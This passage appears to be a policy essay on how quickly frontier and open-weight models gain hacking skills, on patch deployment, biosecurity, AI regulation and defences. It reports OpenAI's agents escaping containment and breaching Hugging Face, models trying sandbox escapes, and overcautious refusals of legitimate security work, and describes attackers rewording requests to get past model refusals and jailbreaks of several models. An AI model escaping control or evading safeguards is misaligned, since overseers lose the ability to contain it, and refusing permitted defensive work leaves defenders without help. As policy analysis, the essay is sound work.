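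VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes by November, while Anthropic counts 629. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, used a narrower category in Anthropic's records, while the 629 includes every fix maintainers have published, whether or not they answered the report. Neither figure includes fixes that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco make privately to their own products. The public record therefore covers the part of the project where progress is likely to be slowest.

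VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws before attackers could use them.

Sending more security reports doesn't help a project that lacks people to read them. The developers of curl were getting so many that since 26 October they have accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public. By VulnCheck's count, they had decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects were not security flaws and that six were low-severity flaws. They had not yet assessed the other nine.

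Checking AI bug reports before sending them seems to help a lot. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning service that checks every finding and sends evidence with it. He reports that projects have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. That is far better than 12%, but 120 reports are easier to handle than thousands, and he is describing his own service. Checking takes skilled people, which is why Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws in May that it had not yet reported to anyone.

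Organisations that own their code fix flaws faster. In three weeks, business customers used Anthropic's security product with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this is mainly because these companies didn't have to go through volunteers.

### Fixes that reveal the flaw

A published fix protects the people who install it but helps attackers target everyone else, because comparing the old and new versions of the program can reveal the flaw. Until recently, experts usually needed weeks to turn that information into a working attack. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for instance, came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix that would have prevented it.

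*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) tested how much Anthropic's models could shorten the time it takes to turn a published fix into a working attack. Given 18 fixes for the part of Firefox that runs websites' code, Mythos Preview built eight working attacks in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. Half of the 18 fixes had been public in Firefox's code for at least 19 days before a release delivered them to users.

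Mythos Preview also built eight attacks from 21 fixes for Windows, at an average cost of about $2,000. Each would give someone with a limited account on a machine complete control of it. Even in organisations that use Microsoft's automatic update service, a fix typically takes seven days to reach 90% of machines, and those machines don't have to restart until day 11.

These results support the frontier view, since Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best public model in the test, managed only two attacks on Firefox and none on Windows. But the Firefox tests left out the browser's other defences, and a real attacker would still have to find targets and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues add that earlier models could probably have done some of this with enough time and a good enough scaffold. If they are right, some of the time defenders had to prepare passed before anyone noticed it had begun.

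By October, a model that anyone could download was doing similar work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out between 17 September and 26 October. The model produced a working attack on all six. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from a user who merely opened a web page. Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing.

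The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment. An attacker would have to repeat some of that work but could then reuse it against every new release. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, previously unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

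Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed, although Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 on those. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since a better open-weight model or better instructions might succeed. The failures do suggest that the Firefox result may not apply to all software. Still, even after Mozilla had fixed hundreds of bugs in the spring with the help of a restricted frontier model, a cheap model could attack six Firefox releases in a row that autumn.

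Defenders can release fixes faster, and Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than a week. Ament and colleagues also recommend keeping fixes secret until they are ready to ship. That may not work for long, because even a hint can be enough for AI to find the flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the fix was public, when he knew only roughly what the flaw concerned.

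Fixes can also fail to reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses security fixes that developers have added to a project's main code but not to a released version. People who use that version stay vulnerable even if they install every update. These missing fixes used to be very hard to find and are now easy to find.

Defenders can avoid much of this race with design changes that block a whole type of attack. Mozilla, for example, changed Firefox to block a method several researchers had used to escape the browser's sandbox. It later saw in its logs that AI models had tried that method many times and failed.

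### How many devices are still exposed

A simple calculation shows why installation matters so much. Suppose that a frontier model finds a flaw and that open-weight models can exploit it six months later. This is within the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking skills in general. The developer takes one month to write a fix, which leaves five months for people to install it. The share of devices still exposed when the capability spreads is

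**exposed share = 2^(−(lag − time to write the fix) ÷ halving time)**

where the halving time is how long it takes for half of the remaining devices to update. If that is one month, the share halves five times and about 3% of devices are still exposed. If it is six months, 56% are. The next table adds other halving times and a lag twice as long.

| Time for half the remaining devices to update | Exposed after a 6-month lag | Exposed after a 12-month lag |
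|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | 0.05% |
| 3 months | 31% | 8% |
| 6 months | 56% | 28% |
| 2 years | 87% | 73% |

Installing updates faster can protect as many devices as a long delay in the spread of the capability. If half of the remaining unpatched devices update every three months instead of every six, the share still exposed when the capability spreads falls from 56% to 31%. At the slower update rate, the lag would have to grow from six months to 11 to achieve the same reduction. A longer lag does little to protect devices that hardly ever update.

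The formula underestimates the exposure from such devices because it assumes that every remaining device is equally likely to update next. If a tenth of devices never update and half of the rest do so each month, about 13% are exposed after six months instead of 3%, and even a much longer lag can't bring the figure below 10%. Even the lower figure would leave about 31,000 of a million devices exposed, and an attacker may need only one of them to get into a hospital's network.

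The example also covers only flaws that defenders found during the buffer. Once attackers have the capability, they can try to exploit each newly fixed flaw before devices receive the fix. If the number of unpatched devices halves every month, about 85% would still lack the fix after a week, and GLM-5.3 needed no more than two days to build each of its attacks on Firefox.

### Old devices

The slowest devices to update are often ones that people depend on. Xiao and colleagues mention industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household gadgets. Owners may be able to stop these devices only at fixed times, or may have to wait for the manufacturer to change the software. Some critical systems need a visit from a technician.

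The software engineer jyn argues that deploying fixes is harder than writing them. A repaired version of Linux, for example, does not protect a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. jyn thinks local governments and hospitals are especially unlikely to find the money for this work. jyn wrote after Z.ai released GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller model than GLM-5.3 that runs on equipment costing roughly $5,000 to $15,000. Other people had already made versions of it with its refusals removed. jyn believed the smaller model was nearly as dangerous as GLM-5.3, but this was a guess because there were no hacking scores for it.

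When nobody can update a device, defenders can still limit the damage from an attack by disconnecting the device from the internet, separating it from the rest of the network or keeping good backups. These measures work even against flaws that nobody has found yet, so owners don't need to wait for a frontier model to find those flaws.

### Where no quick fix exists

Biology has no equivalent of a software update that could make people immune to a new virus. If a vaccine took 12 months to develop and the capability to make the virus became widely available after six, everybody would be vulnerable for the six months in between, however quickly they were willing to get vaccinated.

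Preparation therefore has to begin before anyone knows which virus to expect. Toner, who stresses that she isn't an expert in biosecurity, suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many related viruses. Like Mozilla's design change, these measures don't depend on finding weaknesses one at a time. But they take money and often years, so a lag of a few months between closed and open-weight models is much too short to put them in place from nothing.

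Forecasting matters more here than delaying a model's release. Toner thought the buffer for biology had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The later laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant effect, so that warning may have come early. An early warning is much better than a late one when defences take years to build, and most of what Toner proposes would also help in a natural pandemic.

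## Where each view would put safety effort

Safety measures can target the developers who first build a capability, the ways it spreads, or the places where somebody would use it to do damage. People who hold the frontier view mostly want to target the developers. Those who hold the diffusion view would rather strengthen the defences of software, banks and DNA suppliers, because these work whichever model an attacker has.

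### What developers promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of 12 developers. Most of the policies list dangerous abilities to test for, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and the protections the company will add once a model has these abilities. All 12 developers promise safeguards on released models, and 11 promise to protect the parameters from theft. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

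These promises are voluntary, and companies are reluctant to make them firmer. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not commit to automatically holding back a model that hadn't passed an independent safety test (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*). None of the 12 companies is Chinese, although Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

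Tests before release also come too late if a model can escape during the tests. OpenAI's policy deals with this by requiring safeguards during development once a model reaches the policy's "critical" level. But OpenAI didn't warn until August 2026 that a model might be reaching that level, a month after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The level was evidently set too high to prevent that kind of breach.

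A developer can also restrict who uses a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This keeps attackers out until another developer offers a similar model, but it can also keep out defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because leading American models had refused to help.

Monitoring is also difficult because an attack looks much like an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions by the low-skilled attacker whose logs OALABS studied, GPT-5.2 objected once and Claude Opus 4.5 nine times, according to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026). Each time, the attacker reworded the request and insisted he had permission. Uren concludes that only knowledge of the user's intent can distinguish an attack from an authorised test.

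Still, safeguards on closed models can be much stricter. The Next Web reports that the safety organisation SaferAI couldn't finish a hacking test on the newer Opus 4.7 because it refused so often, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Another group, Far.ai, found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their developers can at least block each method once they know of it.

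### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over developers. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ individual calculations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers of such models, including those who publish the parameters, must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

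Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). If the Commission ordered an open-weight model off the market, people would keep the copies they already had.

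American states rely on disclosure. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and an Illinois law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and in November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The next table draws on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a database of AI laws, and the text of the RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

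| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Company size | Any | Most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Time to report an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Start | Fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

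Under both state laws, a large developer must publish a safety plan and follow it. It must also send officials a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Neither law lets officials block a model because it is dangerous. New York's fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be 3%, or $300 million.

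*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable case for disclosure, but the states' definition of a reportable incident leaves out a lot. For example, the theft of a model's parameters isn't reportable until it leads to death or injury, and by then the thief may have made many copies.

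The Hugging Face breach might not have been reportable either. It killed nobody and presumably did far less than the $1 billion of damage that counts as catastrophic. The only category that could fit is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute whether the breach meets that description, and New York's shorter deadline wouldn't help if the company decided it had nothing to report.

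Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by 4 November 2026, according to 張, although members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In exchange, leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would face audits twice a year (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*). A voluntary White House programme also reviews some closed models for hacking risk, but it reportedly leaves out open-weight models, according to The Next Web.

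### Why rules tied to training weaken

A threshold based on training compute works best if training largely determines what a model can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe in *Position* several ways to extend what a model can do after its developer has finished and tested it.

One way to get better results from a weaker model is to let it run for longer. A Qwen model with four billion parameters matched OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini by writing many solutions to each problem and repeatedly merging them into better ones. DeepSeek V3.2 beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The European and American thresholds for computing power don't count what a model uses when it runs.

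A scaffold can make as much difference. Semgrep's scaffold tripled GPT-5.5's score at finding missing permission checks, and a developer testing that model before release could not have tried every scaffold that outsiders would later build. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that developers ask what a person could get from a model with given resources and time, instead of looking for the model's absolute limit. That question is easier to answer, but the answer goes out of date whenever somebody publishes a better scaffold.

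Later training is harder for the law to handle, and Z.ai credits it for GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2. California and New York add a developer's later training to the original total. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that the EU treats further training by the original developer as part of the same model, so the developer's duties continue.

An outsider who retrains the model has more freedom than its developer. In the EU, outsiders normally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, an outsider could add up to 10²⁵, the EU's threshold for an entire model, without taking on those duties. Reinforcement learning or training on a specialised dataset may need far less compute than that to make a model dangerous at one task.

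Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate companies instead of models. They point out that OpenAI's o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Regulators applying such a threshold would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing power used to generate artificial training data. A law that applied to any company spending more than a set amount on AI research each year would avoid most of these arguments. It would also cover risks that don't belong to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system.

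This approach misses small companies, which could publish a dangerous open-weight model on a modest budget, perhaps by distilling a better one. California and New York impose their main duties only on developers that meet both thresholds.

A fixed compute threshold also stops covering a dangerous ability once developers can produce it with less compute. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years if training efficiency triples each year, or in one year if it rises tenfold. New models could then have that ability without being covered by the American laws, and far more people would have access to it. The EU can designate a model below its threshold, but only if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Californian legislators anticipated the problem and included a finding in their law that models behind the frontier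 may one day pose catastrophic risks and need separate legislation.

### Slowing the spread

Judging by Anthropic's experience, withholding a model prevents distillation better than banning accounts does, but a company can't sell a model it withholds. Governments could punish companies that distill through fraudulent accounts, though this is difficult when the company is in a rival country whose state media defend it.

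The developer of an open-weight model has fewer options, and AISI notes that many of them end when the model is released. Mistral and Cisco have released open-weight safety tools, including a small Mistral model that screens another model's inputs and outputs. These tools help a business that wants to prevent harmful outputs from its chatbot, but a criminal won't install them.

Filtering the training data could provide longer-lasting protection. If a developer removes papers on making viruses more dangerous before training begins, the model has less knowledge for someone to recover by stripping out its refusals. An attacker would have to work out which missing material mattered and supply it. Filtering should work better for biology than for hacking, because finding software flaws requires many of the same skills as ordinary programming. It may also fail to prevent some dangerous abilities,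 since Anthropic's findings on distillation suggest that a model can gain them from text that barely mentions the subject.

Staged release lets some people use a model before everyone can. Z.ai gave its security partners access to GLM-5.3 in the two weeks before it planned to publish the model's parameters. The company admitted that after publication it would have no control over how people modified or used the model. Two weeks adds little to a lag of four to seven months. If Z.ai had offered the model only through its own service for longer, it could have watched for misuse and changed its mind about publication. The delay would also have given competitors time to publish first, which may be why such stages are short.

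Cloud companies, which rent out computers, could check customers' identities or look for suspicious use. Someone who runs a model for unusually long periods to search for software flaws might stand out. Goemans and colleagues see serious legal and commercial obstacles, especially over privacy, and doubt that misuse would always look unusual. A legitimate security firm scanning an operating system would produce much the same pattern. These checks also wouldn't reach someone running a model on a graphics card at home.

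Export controls on chips act earlier, by making it harder for foreign developers to train or run large models. Suppose a control leaves a rival with a tenth of the computing power it would otherwise have had. The rival would reach a given capability about two years late if efficiency triples each year, and one year late if efficiency rises tenfold each year. It could recover some of that time through distillation. Chip controls do almost nothing to prevent fraud or fake images, which people can produce with ordinary hardware, and they don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

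### June 2026

Governments can also restrict access to finished models. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, and on 16 June Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Critics of such restrictions could cite the timing. On 26 June, Uren called keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and urged governments to prepare for everyone having a model like Mythos on a desktop computer.

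The episode shows that the United States could no longer keep foreigners from a certain level of AI ability by restricting an American company. A foreign user or a criminal who lost access to Claude could download GLM-5.2, which was only about four months behind on short hacking tasks.

But it doesn't show that the restriction was useless. GLM-5.2 was still far behind Mythos Preview at turning flaws into working attacks, so a foreign attacker with the open-weight model lacked much of that ability. Uren conceded that an earlier open model, Kimi 2.5, was worse than its closed rivals at finding and exploiting flaws. Mythos on every desktop was a forecast in June, and it came much closer to being true in October, when GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox.

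The restriction did not cause the release of GLM-5.2, at least in any simple way. Developing a model takes months, so Z.ai must have started well before June. The later growth in the use of open-weight models may not be due to the restriction either, since their share of tokens on Vercel's gateway had already more than doubled between April and June.

The restriction probably also hindered defence. Hospitals, banks and software developers outside the United States need to find their own flaws, and an attacker who breaks into a foreign supplier can reach its American customers. Restricting access by nationality is a crude way to separate attackers from defenders. Project Glasswing selected organisations by what they would do with the model, which makes more sense if the aim is to use the lag well.

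### Defences that work against any model

Software maintenance is the most developed defence at the point of harm. Fixing a flaw stops attackers who rely on it, whether they use Mythos or no AI at all, but only on devices whose owners install the fix.

Banks can do something similar against fraud. If a bank delays a large payment to a new account, or a company confirms changed payment details by calling a number it already has, a cloned voice becomes much less useful. The fraudster may still coach some victims through the checks. Delays also inconvenience honest customers, which limits how strict a bank can be.

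Identity checks on sellers can make it harder to distribute harmful tools. Google planned to start requiring verified accounts in September 2026 for apps in its Play store and six other Android app stores, and to extend the requirement worldwide in 2027. That could make it riskier to publish another clone of DeepNude, though people could still use stolen identities or distribute the tools through websites.

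In biology, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders against dangerous sequences and verify who is buying. Goemans and colleagues note that the US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen their orders. An attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant, so this rule helps mainly by giving suppliers a commercial reason to screen everyone. Attackers can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

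Militaries and police forces can defend against drones directly. Jammers work poorly against drones with onboard AI or fibre-optic cables, but nets and interceptor drones can work however the attacking drone steers. Arms rules also hinder attackers, particularly small groups, because explosives are easier to control than hobbyist computers. These rules do much less to stop Russia, which makes its own weapons.

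Police can also attack the services that criminals depend on. In June 2026, an international police effort called Operation Endgame took down 106 servers and domains that spread malicious software through hacked websites. Criminals often rebuild these services. Uren reports that one service hit in May 2024 was back by October, another returned within three months and a third within six. Even so, the criminals who use them lose time and money, and trust each other less afterwards.

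A police operation therefore gains about as much time as the lag in hacking skill. But the police can raid the same service again, while the lag for a particular capability happens only once.

### Which factor each measure reduces

The harm formula makes these very different measures easier to compare:

| Measure | Main factor it reduces | Whom it reaches | How long it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment during tests | Attempts by the model itself | The developer's own models | Until a model finds a way out |
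| Restricted access | Actors with access | Everyone without permission | Until a rival or open-weight model catches up |
| Monitoring and bans | Attempts per actor | Users of closed models | While they keep using those models |
| Staged release | Actors with access | Everyone except early users | Two planned weeks for GLM-5.3 |
| Chip export controls | Actors with access | Mainly foreign developers | Perhaps a year or two per capability |
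| Software updates | Chance of success | Attackers who rely on the repaired flaw | Permanently, on updated devices |
| Payment checks | Chance of success and damage | Most fraudsters | While banks keep checking |
| DNA screening | Chance of success | People who must order DNA | Until they find another source |
| Police operations | Attempts per actor | Customers of the targeted service | Often three to six months |

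The measures near the top can reduce a factor almost to zero, but usually for a limited time. If only five organisations can use a dangerous model, the safeguards need to cover only those five. The defences further down keep working after a company such as Z.ai publishes a model, but they have to work against everyone, including people nobody has identified.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability will cause $1 billion of harm a year once it spreads. Restrictions on leading developers could delay the spread by six months. A defence could halve the harm, but it would take two years to build, starting from the date when the capability would spread without restrictions. Counting from that date, the total harm would be:

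| | After three years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | $3.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Six-month delay | $2.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Defence ready after two years | $2.5 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Both | $2.0 billion | $5.5 billion |

The delay and the defence save the same amount over three years, but over ten the defence saves eight times as much. The delay saves $500 million even if defenders waste the time and never build the defence. If the defence were ready from the start, the same delay would save only $250 million. Delays are therefore worth most while a defence is still being built.

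This example leaves out harms that can't be undone. If the harm is an engineered pandemic that might happen once, a six-month delay during which almost nobody can cause it could be very valuable, particularly if vaccine developers are close to success. The example also assumes that the capability stays dangerous for ten years. If attackers moved on to something new after three years, the defence would lose its advantage over the delay.

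### When developer controls still help

Controls on leading developers can delay misuse only while no equivalent model is freely available. To judge whether a restriction is still worthwhile, officials should therefore test the best open-weight model on the dangerous task itself, because general scores can overstate or understate its lag behind the leading models by months.

Controls on leading developers would not help at any stage with some harms, such as those from drone guidance and fake nude images. Efforts to limit these harms have to rely almost entirely on defences and ordinary criminal law.

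Loss of control is the opposite case, because a model can cause harm before it has spread at all. The victim's ordinary security still matters, as Hugging Face's weaknesses showed, but containment is the only measure aimed at the problem's source. It is also the hardest measure to replace under the diffusion view, since DNA screening and faster software updates don't make a model less likely to try to leave its sandbox.

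### Money and attention

Using several measures together is appealing because their effects multiply. Suppose a closed model's safeguards stop half of the people trying to make a biological weapon, DNA screening stops 80% of those who remain, and better preparation for outbreaks halves the damage. Together, these measures leave 5% of the original expected harm (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). If an equally capable open-weight model makes the safeguards irrelevant, the figure rises to 10%, compared with 100% if the safeguards had been the only measure.

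The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the measures fail independently. People who can get round a model's safeguards may also be better than average at deceiving a DNA supplier. If screening stopped only 40% of them, 15% of the harm would remain.

Goemans and colleagues, who favour such a mix, acknowledge the objection that it spreads resources thinly and produces a fragmented patchwork of rules. The objection is serious because half-implementing a measure can achieve much less than half of its benefit. If nine out of ten DNA suppliers screen their orders, screening stops 90% of attackers who choose a supplier at random, but hardly any who look for the supplier that doesn't screen. A government that pays for most of a screening system, a few model inspectors and occasional police raids could end up with very little protection for its money.

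These measures only partly compete for money, because different parties pay for them. New York charges large developers for the cost of running its AI office, and OpenAI pays to monitor its own agents. Banks that must refund defrauded customers already have a reason to prevent fraud. Public money should therefore go first to things that neither developers nor victims have enough reason to fund, such as complete DNA screening and help for the volunteers who maintain widely used software. It should also pay for model inspectors, since a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own containment, but a small expert team costs little compared with replacing a hospital's old equipment.

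Attention is harder to divide. A legislature may pass only one major AI law in several years, and the senior engineers who could contain a frontier model may also be the ones who could help secure a power grid. When attention is limited, the three questions about harm lead to different priorities. Someone concerned with present losses would start with fraud, while someone concerned with the worst case would start with containment and biology. Someone who wants the most benefit from extra effort would look for important measures that few people are working on, and those measures could address either concern.

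Even a mixed approach has to either allow or forbid a developer to publish a dangerous model's parameters. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders, and that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both arguments are about hacking, where defenders can at least use the same model to find and fix flaws. Delangue's argument would be much weaker for a model that gave novices real help with making a virus, because having a copy of the model doesn't protect anyone from infection. A government could reasonably allow publication of a model that helps hackers after giving defenders several months with it, and forbid publication of one that helps people make viruses until the physical defences exist.
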